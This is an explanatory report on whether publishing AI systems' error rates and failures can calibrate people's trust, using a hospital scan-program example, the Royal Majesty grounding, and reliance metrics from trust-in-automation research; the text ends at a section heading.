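# Whether disclosing AI failures can calibrate trust, and what calibrated public trust would mean for deployment

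## Trust, reliance and reliability

Failure disclosure is the practice of telling users or the public about an AI system's errors, biases and limits. The disclosure may come from the company that built the system, the organisation that runs it, or an outsider such as a regulator or a journalist. People often trust an automated system more or less than its record warrants, and advocates of disclosure hope that news of its failures will bring their trust closer to what the system can do. Researchers call that match calibrated trust. Much of their vocabulary predates present-day AI and comes from studies of autopilots, ships' bridges and factory controllers.

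Radiology tools made up about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Many of these tools run with little monitoring, and clinicians have to work out for themselves which outputs to believe. Suppose one hospital tests its program for detecting bleeding in head CT scans and publishes its finding that the program is wrong on 9.5% of scans. Should patients then trust the program less, more, or differently?

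A published error rate of 9.5% can justify trusting the program less, more or differently. A patient who imagined that the program never erred has reason to trust it less, and one who thought it failed a third of the time has reason to trust it more. A patient may also have reason to trust its all-clears more than its alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the program misses 5 of the bleeds and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 900 clean scans. Those 95 errors make up the published 9.5%. But an all-clear is right 810 times out of 815, or more than 99% of the time, while an alarm is right only 95 times out of 185, or about 51%. Patients can't work out these figures from the overall error rate alone, but one who knew them could rely heavily on an all-clear and would treat an alarm mainly as a reason for a radiologist to look.

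### Four terms

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the definition of trust used most often in this field. It describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the system's output or handing it a task.

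Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one step in a chain they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Those definitions equate trust with an intention or the result of behaviour, which also depend on workload, time and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust a controller completely and still leave it off because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand.

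The gap between attitude and behaviour is easy to find with AI. Some software researchers have measured trust by the share of AI-generated code that programmers accept. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) objects that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), describes a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. So if patients go on accepting the program's results after the hospital publishes the error rate, the hospital has learned little about whether their trust changed.

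Many philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine, because they think trust involves the risk of betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out this account, which comes from Annette Baier, and on it a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them. On this view, patients merely rely on the scan program, because it has no goodwill towards them. Everett and colleagues reply that how people treat AI is a separate question, and cite participants who found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This report keeps Lee and See's meaning of "trust", which doesn't require the machine to have motives. The hospital does have motives, and it can betray a patient in Baier's sense.

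Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The scan program's reliability when it clears a scan differs from its reliability when it raises an alarm, and both may change with a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Trustworthiness is broader and includes whatever makes trust in the system deserved. This includes the conduct of the people who run it, such as whether anyone audits the answers and whether the hospital would withdraw the program if its answers got worse. Patients seem to care about this conduct. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, with human oversight as the main selling point.

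Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. A patient reads about a misdiagnosis by another company's program in another country, and she trusts the local program less. Neither the local program nor the hospital has changed, and she still has the scan because no other is available. On a short-staffed night, the radiologists rely on the program more, accepting alarms they would normally check, though they trust it no more than they did the day before. Then the hospital disbands its audit team without telling anyone. The error rate is the same the next morning, and patients and doctors carry on as before, but they have less reason to trust the program.

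Reliability is the hardest to change alone, because it is one of the things that make trust deserved. A brief fault comes close to doing so. Suppose the program misses more bleeds for an afternoon, until the auditors notice and switch it off. Until then, nobody's trust or reliance has changed. The arrangement is arguably still as trustworthy too, because catching such faults was part of what made it worth trusting.

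### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. All three terms describe conduct, whereas overtrust and undertrust are errors of attitude. Misuse often results from overtrust, and disuse from undertrust, but both can have other causes.

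Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted off course and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket at about 22:25 the next day, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Lee and See write that 24 hours passed between the cable coming loose and the grounding, but it was about 33 hours according to the times in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million.

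The officers had several chances to notice the error. One took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes because it appeared where the electronic map led him to expect it, though it probably came from a buoy marking a wreck. His successor never saw the next buoy, told the captain that he had, and did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. A second navigation system on the bridge would have exposed the error, but he did not consult it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) suggests that, because GPS had proved so dependable, the officers may have thought the traditional check against an independent source unnecessary. Their trust in GPS and their reliance on it did not change when its reliability fell, from an accuracy of 100 metres to an error of 17 miles.

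The case is awkward for anyone who puts faith in disclosure, because warnings existed. The GPS receiver displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that the satellite position was no longer valid. Every watch officer testified that he had not seen "SOL". The main console, where they were looking, showed no change. The autopilot's manufacturer had cautioned, at the end of the operating manual, that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the equipment. The NTSB therefore blamed poor design and training as well as the officers' overreliance.

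Lee and See take their example of disuse from paper mills, where Shoshana Zuboff found, in research published in 1988, that some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes a "crisis of trust" among pulp-mill workers, who were unsure what the symbols on their screens meant or what pressing a button did. Operators used to judge a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of its fire. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," one told Zuboff. Calling the rejection disuse assumes that the controllers worked well enough to deserve use, but Lee and See give no performance figures. The workers had lost the evidence they once relied on to check the process, so some caution on their part seems reasonable.

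According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a more common cause of disuse. The hospital's scan program correctly clears 90% of healthy scans, yet almost half of its alarms are false because healthy scans outnumber bleeds nine to one. If only one scan in a hundred showed a bleed, fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. Designers who choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is can end up with a device that its users learn to ignore.

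### What trust rests on

Lee and See group people's grounds for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliable, predictable and competent at its task the system is and has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The scheme adapts an older account of trust between people, based on ability, integrity and benevolence. Software has no benevolence, so purpose has to refer to its designers' intentions.

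The officers of the *Royal Majesty* seem to have trusted GPS on performance alone, because it had always worked. The NTSB found that they knew little about its process, specifically its dead-reckoning mode. Lee and See argue that trust with a single basis is volatile and becomes sturdier with several. They add that people infer one basis from another. Someone who watches a system perform well will guess that its methods are sound, and someone who knows its purpose may trust it before seeing it work. In an experiment they cite, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust.

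Good performance does not always lead to trust. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust, and give the example of autonomous weapons. These could turn out to be more efficient than soldiers, but people still strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

A disclosure can bear on performance, process or purpose. An error rate is evidence about performance. If the hospital adds that the program was trained only on adults' scans, patients learn something about process, and parents learn to be wary when the program is used on their children's scans. A leaked memo showing that the hospital bought the program to spend less on radiologists would be evidence about purpose, even if the error rate were excellent. A poor error rate that the hospital publishes voluntarily is a reason to trust the program less, but perhaps also a reason to trust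 the hospital more.

### Kinds of failure disclosure

Disclosures of AI failures can give people quite different information. A report of a single incident describes how something went wrong once, such as a program missing a bleed that a doctor found six hours later. It can be vivid and instructive about causes, but it doesn't show how often the program fails, and it would read the same whether the program missed one bleed in fifty scans or one in fifty thousand. Hospitals have a growing number of places to send such reports. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, describes how ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, expanded its network to include problems with AI.

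An error rate gives failures as a share of all cases tested, but readers still have to guess which cases go wrong. The rate also holds only for scans like those in the test.

In an explained limitation, the hospital says where the program is weak and why, as in the example of the children's scans. It can do this before any child is harmed. Developers often put such statements in model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) presents a registry of these cards for hospitals choosing AI tools.

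A warning attached to a single answer applies to the scan the doctor is reading and arrives as the doctor is making a decision. "SOL" on the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver was such a warning, though it was badly placed. Warnings like these need something like the second AI model described in the Stanford HAI brief, which assesses a brain-bleed detector's output in real time.

A finding of bias shows that errors fall more heavily on some people than on others, or lean consistently in one direction. An overall error rate can hide this. The scan program misses 5 bleeds in every 100, but it might miss 4 in 100 among nine-tenths of the patients and 14 in 100 among the remaining tenth, and the average would still be 5. A patient in the smaller group who relies on the published average will trust the program too much. Hospital guidance summarised in the Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance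 on responsible use of AI* (2026) recommends that vendors provide bias-testing data and that hospitals keep testing for bias after deployment.

Telling patients that AI was involved in their care is a separate matter from all of these. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports a debate on that question between a hospital group's chief health information officer, a health company's chief executive and a cardiologist at a federal research agency. The guidance that the Academic Pediatric Association summarises puts disclosure of AI use under patient privacy and transparency, and performance monitoring under a separate heading. A notice that "AI assisted in reading this scan" contains no information about how often the AI is wrong. Patients may well trust the result less after reading it, but their trust would drop by the same amount whether the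 program was excellent or terrible.

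## What trust in an AI system should match

Lee and See picture calibrated trust as a graph, with an automated system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical axis. Someone on the diagonal line rising from the corner trusts the system as much as it deserves. Anyone above the line overtrusts it. Lee and See call the area below the line distrust, though "undertrust" is a better word for trust that merely falls short. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that distrust involves believing that the other party may not act in one's interest. A patient who has never heard of the scan program lacks trust in it but has no such belief.

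Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability, and resolution is how much that trust changes as capability changes. Suppose a patient gives a trust score of 70 out of 100 to a program that is right 60% of the time, and 75 to one that is right 95% of the time. Her resolution is poor because her trust rises by only 5 points when accuracy rises by 35. Someone who gave every program 75 would have no resolution, but would still be perfectly calibrated for any program that was right 75% of the time.

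Lee and See add specificity, which can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees, as when a patient trusts the scan program's all-clears more than its alarms. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* showed neither, since they trusted the GPS whichever mode it was in and kept trusting it after the cable came loose.

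The graph is useful, but its axes have no common unit. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from an AI model that was 86% accurate. Participants who saw its verdicts without explanations rated their trust in it at 4.45 on a seven-point scale. That could be too much trust or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to 86%. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what percentage of answers they think the AI gets right, but someone who correctly says "86%" still has to decide whether to accept the next answer.

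### Right on average

Suppose another of the hospital's programs looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. It is right 80% of the time, and a junior doctor working alone is right 60% of the time. If she took "trust should equal reliability" literally, she might follow the program in 80% of cases, picked at random, and her own judgement in the rest. She would then be right 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). Always following it would give her 80%. If she could follow it exactly when it was right, she would reach 92%, because she would also correctly read 12 of the 20 X-rays per hundred that it gets wrong. So following the program as often as it is right on average is the wrong goal, and gives worse results than always following it.

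The 92% figure assumes that her mistakes are independent of the program's. If the same X-rays are hard for both, she might be right on only 5 of the program's 20 errors, and her accuracy could not exceed 85% even if she always chose correctly when to follow it. If she were wrong on all 20, the maximum would be 80%.

The doctor also needs a way to tell when the program is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, she should always follow the program when it is better than she is on average, and never when it is worse. Systematic errors give her a chance to do better.

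Knowing even one fact about where an AI program fails can help a doctor use it. Suppose a program reads 95% of adults' X-rays correctly but only 35% of children's, and a quarter of the patients are children. Its average accuracy is 80%. If the doctor is right 60% of the time with either group and knows only the program's average, her best choice is to follow it for every patient. If she also knows that it does badly on children's X-rays, she can follow it for adults, use her own judgment for children, and be right about 86% of the time.

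Jacovi and colleagues apply this argument to an extreme case, a model that does no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model does well on certain kinds of cases, a user can reasonably trust it on those. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends mainly on whether the user can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and has little to do with its general performance.

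### When a check is worth its cost

The doctor can also ask a senior radiologist to check the program's output. Let p be the chance that the output is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check. If a check catches every error, it is worth doing when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. With a loss of $1,000 and a check that costs $20, she should check any output that has less than a 98% chance of being right. At 95%, the expected loss is $50, so she should ask for the check. At 99%, it is only $10, so she should accept the output without one.

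Real checks miss some errors. If the radiologist catches only 30% of the program's errors, the check at 95% saves an expected $15, which no longer covers its cost.

Even when trust is calibrated, how much a person should rely on a system therefore depends on how much harm an error would do and how much a check costs. The scan program's all-clears are wrong 5 times in 815, or once in 163. Checking 163 of them at $20 each costs $3,260 and would cover one missed bleed on average. A missed bleed surely costs more than that, so a second look is worthwhile if the radiologist is likely to spot the bleed. A film recommendation with the same chance of being wrong would not be worth checking, so the two users could have identical trust and sensibly act differently.

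The rule can also be used to calculate the cost of poor resolution. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on five-sixths of its X-rays and 75% on the rest. With the same $1,000 loss and $20 check, a doctor who knows only the average will check everything, at $20 per X-ray. If she can recognise the difficult sixth, she will check only those, and her average cost, including the errors she lets through, will fall to about $11.67 per X-ray.

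### Measuring the fit

Researchers have rarely measured calibration in Lee and See's sense. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Most commonly, the studies compared trust ratings of a more reliable system with ratings of a less reliable one, and called trust calibrated if the more reliable system scored higher. But people can rank two systems correctly and still overtrust both: they might give 95 out of 100 to a system that is right 90% of the time, and 80 to one that is right 60% of the time. Both this comparison and correlations between trust and reliability come closer to measuring resolution than calibration, because trust can rise with reliability while staying too high throughout.

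A more direct approach is to subtract the system's trustworthiness from the user's trust. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's trust, H, and its own trustworthiness, M, each between 0 and 1. The software reports overtrust if H − M exceeds a chosen threshold, and undertrust if it falls below the negative of that threshold. The result depends on how well H and M are measured. About 85% of the weight in H comes from whether the user accepted the chatbot's outputs, and only 15% from the user's own ratings, so H mostly measures reliance. M depends on an observer's judgement of events in the conversation. After 144 logged steps, Ding and colleagues concluded that a future version should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

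Asking people how much they rely on an AI can't replace observing how they use it. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

Many researchers therefore count decisions, using two rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
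- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which usually means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance. If overreliance is the only measure, people score best by rejecting every output, including the correct ones.

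Even with both rates, a researcher can't tell whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Schemmer and colleagues solve this by asking for an answer before the AI gives its advice and again afterwards. They then leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right
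- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

The wrist X-ray example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose three junior doctors each read 100 of the X-rays and are right on 60, with mistakes unrelated to the program's. Each doctor agrees with the program on 56 X-rays, correctly on 48 and wrongly on 8, and keeps the shared answer. On the other 44 they disagree, and the program is right on 32 and the doctor on 12. Doctor A always accepts the program's answer when they disagree, while Doctors B and C try to judge when to accept it.

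| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way when the program is right (of 32) | 32 | 24 | 26 |
| Gives way when the program is wrong (of 12) | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 55% | 70% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 75% | 81% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Reliance loss | 100% | 42% | 0% |
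| Discrimination loss | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Doctor B accepted 11 of the program's 20 errors, an overreliance rate of 55%, but she had already made 8 of those mistakes herself. She switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one only three times. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because misleading someone is worse than failing to correct them.

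Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions, which is a good reason to report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance, meaning people accepted more good advice, compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation, meaning they resisted bad advice less often.

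A single combined score can hide such a trade-off or make people seem more skilled than they are. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise such a score just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they didn't measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

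Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the deeper objection that all these counts score decisions in hindsight. If the program is right on 95% of adults' X-rays and the doctor on 60%, she makes a good decision by following it, even when it turns out to be wrong, but an overreliance rate counts those cases as her mistakes. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

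Their method needs four scores. R₀ is the score from always following whichever is better on average, the AI or the person. R is the ideal decision-maker's score. Rₘ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did, in cases where the two disagreed. B is the real person's score. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom
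- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following it in the wrong cases

For the X-rays, R₀ is 80, and R is 92 if each image contains enough clues to show who is right. Doctor B gave way to the program on 27 of the 44 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker limited to 27 would choose only X-rays on which the program was right, and would score 87. Doctor B scored 81, losing five points by giving way too seldom and six by choosing the wrong X-rays. That is one point more than always obeying the program would score. Doctor C gave way 32 times, the ideal number, but did no better than Doctor A because the program was wrong on six of those 32.

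Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The reanalysis suggests that telling participants to trust the AI less would barely have helped, but telling them which answers to doubt might have.

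This measure is the only one of the group that can account for stakes, because its scores can be in dollars or lives instead of correct answers. It also requires the most of researchers, who need to know people's first answers and can apply it only to a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, so Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses an upper bound, which assumes the ideal decision-maker has something close to hindsight. A cruder estimate, which groups similar cases together, supported the same conclusions. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

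### Which reliability counts

All these measures depend on a figure for how good the AI is, and there is usually more than one. The hotel-review model was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that the model would be wrong on half of them, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who trusted it at 86% would have been calibrated to its general accuracy but would have trusted it far too much on those reviews. The choice of figure also affects whether the experiment succeeded. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Participants who saw explanations got 54% right by themselves and 56% with advice, which meets that definition if the AI's own score is 50% but not if it is 86%.

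An average can also overstate how dependable a system is. Suppose testers ask a language model 100 questions, each in five slightly different wordings, and 15 of the 500 answers are wrong. The model is right 97% of the time, but if each wrong answer is to a different question, it answers only 85 of the 100 questions correctly in all five wordings.

Someone who asks a question once and would notice a silly answer can reasonably use the 97% figure, but a company that needs the right answer however its customers word the question should use the 85% figure. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the whole job will be right only 54% of the time. The 85% figure is still an average over questions, so it doesn't measure how the model would do on the questions it handles worst, or against someone trying to trick it.

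Trust should also reflect how accurate the model is on the user's own task. If most of a model's errors came on questions about images, someone who used it to read charts would have reason to trust it less than its overall score suggests, and someone who gave it only text would have reason to trust it more. Ding and colleagues found a related flaw in their chatbot, which started from a general benchmark when estimating its own trustworthiness, even if the user's task was a legal or hiring question. A benchmark is a reasonable starting point if nothing better exists, but a few dozen checked answers from the actual task may soon be more useful. Trust should likewise reflect accuracy on the user's own patients where that differs from the average.

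Even the right figure is uncertain, and it goes out of date. The scan program missed 5 of 100 bleeds in the hospital's test. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true miss rate from under 2% to about 11%. If the vendor then updates the program, the old test is only indirect evidence about the new version, and the hospital may need many months to collect another 100 bleeds. Until then, trust in the new version has to rest mostly on process and purpose, such as whether the vendor tests each update on old cases and whether the hospital would notice a decline.

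Trust in an AI system should match the probability, given the available evidence, that the version in use is right about the kind of case at hand. How much to check its answers then depends on that probability and on the stakes. A published accuracy figure is useful to the extent that it is close to that probability.

### Trust for the right reason

A person can trust a system the right amount by luck. Suppose a patient trusts a program that reads scans at exactly the right level because it has a reassuring name. Her trust would stay the same if the program got worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so even an excellent system can receive unwarranted trust. Researchers can test for this link by making a system better or worse and checking whether trust changes with it. Wischnewski and colleagues list reputation and human-like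 features among the things that can raise trust without making a system more reliable.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. A user may see that the system reasons soundly or observe that its outputs are good. They also insist that anyone who talks about trust should state what the system is trusted to do, which they call a contract. A patient might have warranted trust that the program will find a bleed on her scan, but no grounds for trusting it to keep the scan private.

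Trust can be warranted without being calibrated, and the reverse. If a patient's trust rises and falls with the program's accuracy but is always 20 points too high, it responds to the right cause and is still miscalibrated. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted GPS because it had given accurate positions for years, so in one sense its past trustworthiness had caused their trust. But their trust did not respond when the receiver lost its satellites. The causal test therefore needs a time limit, just as calibration needs temporal specificity.

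Disclosing failures calibrates trust only if people's trust depends on what the disclosure reveals, so that readers of a good record end up trusting the system more than readers of a bad one. A notice that lowers everyone's trust by the same amount, whatever the system's record, doesn't calibrate trust, even if trust happens to land at the right level.

### Decisions without an answer key

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust is too narrow an aim. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct and trusting it was reasonable, but neither fact settles whether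 the hiker decided well.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they don't and perhaps can't. They argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, because it requires someone who can tell whether an output was correct. It also requires a fixed standard, but an AI adviser may change what its user wants. And calibration reduces the decision to whether to accept the advice. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced, and no measure of trust in the tool would include those options.

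Benk and Sokol argue that the mathematical framework Guo and colleagues supply for calibration assumes known payoffs and an ideal benchmark, so it works only after someone has settled what the problem is. This objection to the view that calibration needs only better mathematics seems right, though limited.

Lee and See's idea of functional specificity offers a stronger reply. The tool was reliable about distance but gave no information about shelter, so a hiker with properly specific trust would have relied on it only for distance and looked elsewhere for shelter. On this view the hiker's trust was too broad, and calibrating it separately for each kind of question would have helped. Large-world decisions usually contain small-world questions like the one about distance, and people still need to know which of them an AI answers well. Benk and Sokol could respond that the hard part was realising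 that shelter mattered, and that calibrated trust would not have made the hiker think of it. But they claim only that researchers use trust calibration as a general-purpose goal without checking whether its assumptions hold, not that trust is irrelevant.

Their criticism applies especially to chatbots. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly on classification tasks, where each output is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it. Requests to a generative model often have no single right answer, and a user may keep half of the text it produces and rewrite the rest. A hospital can publish how often its program misses a bleed, but it would struggle to publish an error rate for a chatbot's advice on whether a frail patient should have surgery. The patient, the surgeon and the family might disagree about whether the advice was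 right even after they knew the outcome.

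## Why disclosing failures should bring trust closer to reliability

The argument for publishing a system's failures, such as the bleeds that the hospital's scan program misses, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People hold beliefs about how reliable a system is, and their trust depends on those beliefs.
2. A disclosure of the system's failures is evidence about how reliable it is.
3. People revise their beliefs toward the evidence they receive.
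4. Therefore, people who trusted the system too much will come to trust it less, and people who trusted it too little will come to trust it more.

Disclosing failures could increase trust among people who expected more of them. A patient who expected 40 errors in 100 scans and learns that there were 10 has reason to trust the program more. If this argument is sound, the hospital can publish one record for everybody, without first finding out who trusts the program too much and who trusts it too little.

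### Who has made the argument

Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and to show users how a system had performed in the past and in which situations. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) apply similar ideas to robots that work alongside people. They use "trust dampening" for a robot's attempts to lower its partner's excessive expectations, for example by showing what a failure looks like or displaying its performance history. Trust repair raises trust that has fallen too low, often through an apology or an explanation. They also propose that transparency calibrates trust by giving people accurate information about the robot. They offer these ideas as propositions to test, not as findings.

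Dampening lowers trust and repair raises it, so choosing between them requires knowing whether a person trusts the robot too much or too little. A robot that warns of a failure that never happens may lose trust it deserved. Some of the repair methods that de Visser and colleagues list, such as insisting that no error occurred, might raise trust without giving any evidence that the robot is reliable. In principle, an honest record of successes and failures avoids both problems.

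*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) treats calibrating trust as a learning problem. People need to know what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. Without that knowledge, they rely on rules of thumb, earlier attitudes and superficial cues. Haritz and colleagues also warn that communication about an unsafe or poorly understood system produces unjustified confidence. For example, a hospital that has never tested its AI program can't calibrate anyone's trust by being open about it.

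People could in theory learn a system's reliability by using it, but serious failures may be too rare for that. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a "calibration debt", in which a run of satisfactory results increases people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants. The scan program's all-clears are wrong about once in 163. A doctor who acts on 50 of them has almost a three-in-four chance of encountering no missed bleeds, and may stop asking for worthwhile second looks. A hospital that pools 8,150 all-clears should find about 50 missed bleeds, so it has good reason to keep a shared record and let the doctor see it.

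Regulators have adopted much of this reasoning. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, recommends telling users about a device's "known biases or failure modes" and reporting both its successes and failures. The regulators want people to make informed decisions, but they also expect transparency to foster trust and encourage adoption. Those aims conflict whenever accurate disclosure should make people trust a device less.

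The EU has written a version of this argument into law. According to *Article 13* in the European Commission's guide to the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk AI system must state how accurate it is, what could change that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This information is meant to help the organisation using the system interpret its output and "use it appropriately". The rule therefore concerns how organisations rely on AI, and in a hospital the information goes to the hospital rather than its patients. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

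### The updating rule

Statisticians have an exact version of the premise that people revise toward evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people ought to learn from an AI system's right and wrong answers:

new estimate = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's earlier estimate of how often the system is right, c is the number of successes in the new evidence, and f is the number of failures. S is the weight of the earlier estimate, measured in observations. Someone with an estimate of 60% and an S of 10 reasons as if she had already seen six successes and four failures. She adds the new cases to the ten imagined ones and calculates the overall success rate.

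In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) estimated S in their original experiment by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the rule, the two replies should differ by 1 ÷ (S + 1), which is about 9 percentage points when S is 10. A stubborn person's replies are close together. The researchers set S at 10 for some participants whose replies were unusable, so 10 is a convenient example value but not a measurement of how stubborn people usually are.

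Suppose two patients both have an S of 10. The believer thinks the scan program is right 95% of the time, and the sceptic thinks it is right 60% of the time. Both read that it got 90 scans right and 10 wrong. The believer's estimate moves to about 90% (99.5 ÷ 110) and the sceptic's to about 87% (96 ÷ 110). Their estimates were 35 points apart and are now about 3 points apart, and both are close to the program's actual record.

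The rule produces this result because the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the success rate in the record. With 100 new cases against 10 imagined ones, each patient's estimate ends up one-eleventh as far from 90% as it began. A believer with an S of 1,000 would move only to 94.5%. Such a small change could reflect stubbornness, but it would be reasonable if her earlier estimate came from a thousand scans she had checked herself.

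Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates about half as far as the rule prescribes. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because people who revise too little can still revise in the right direction. Evidence that moves estimates in the wrong direction would be a more serious problem for the argument.

### The missing denominator

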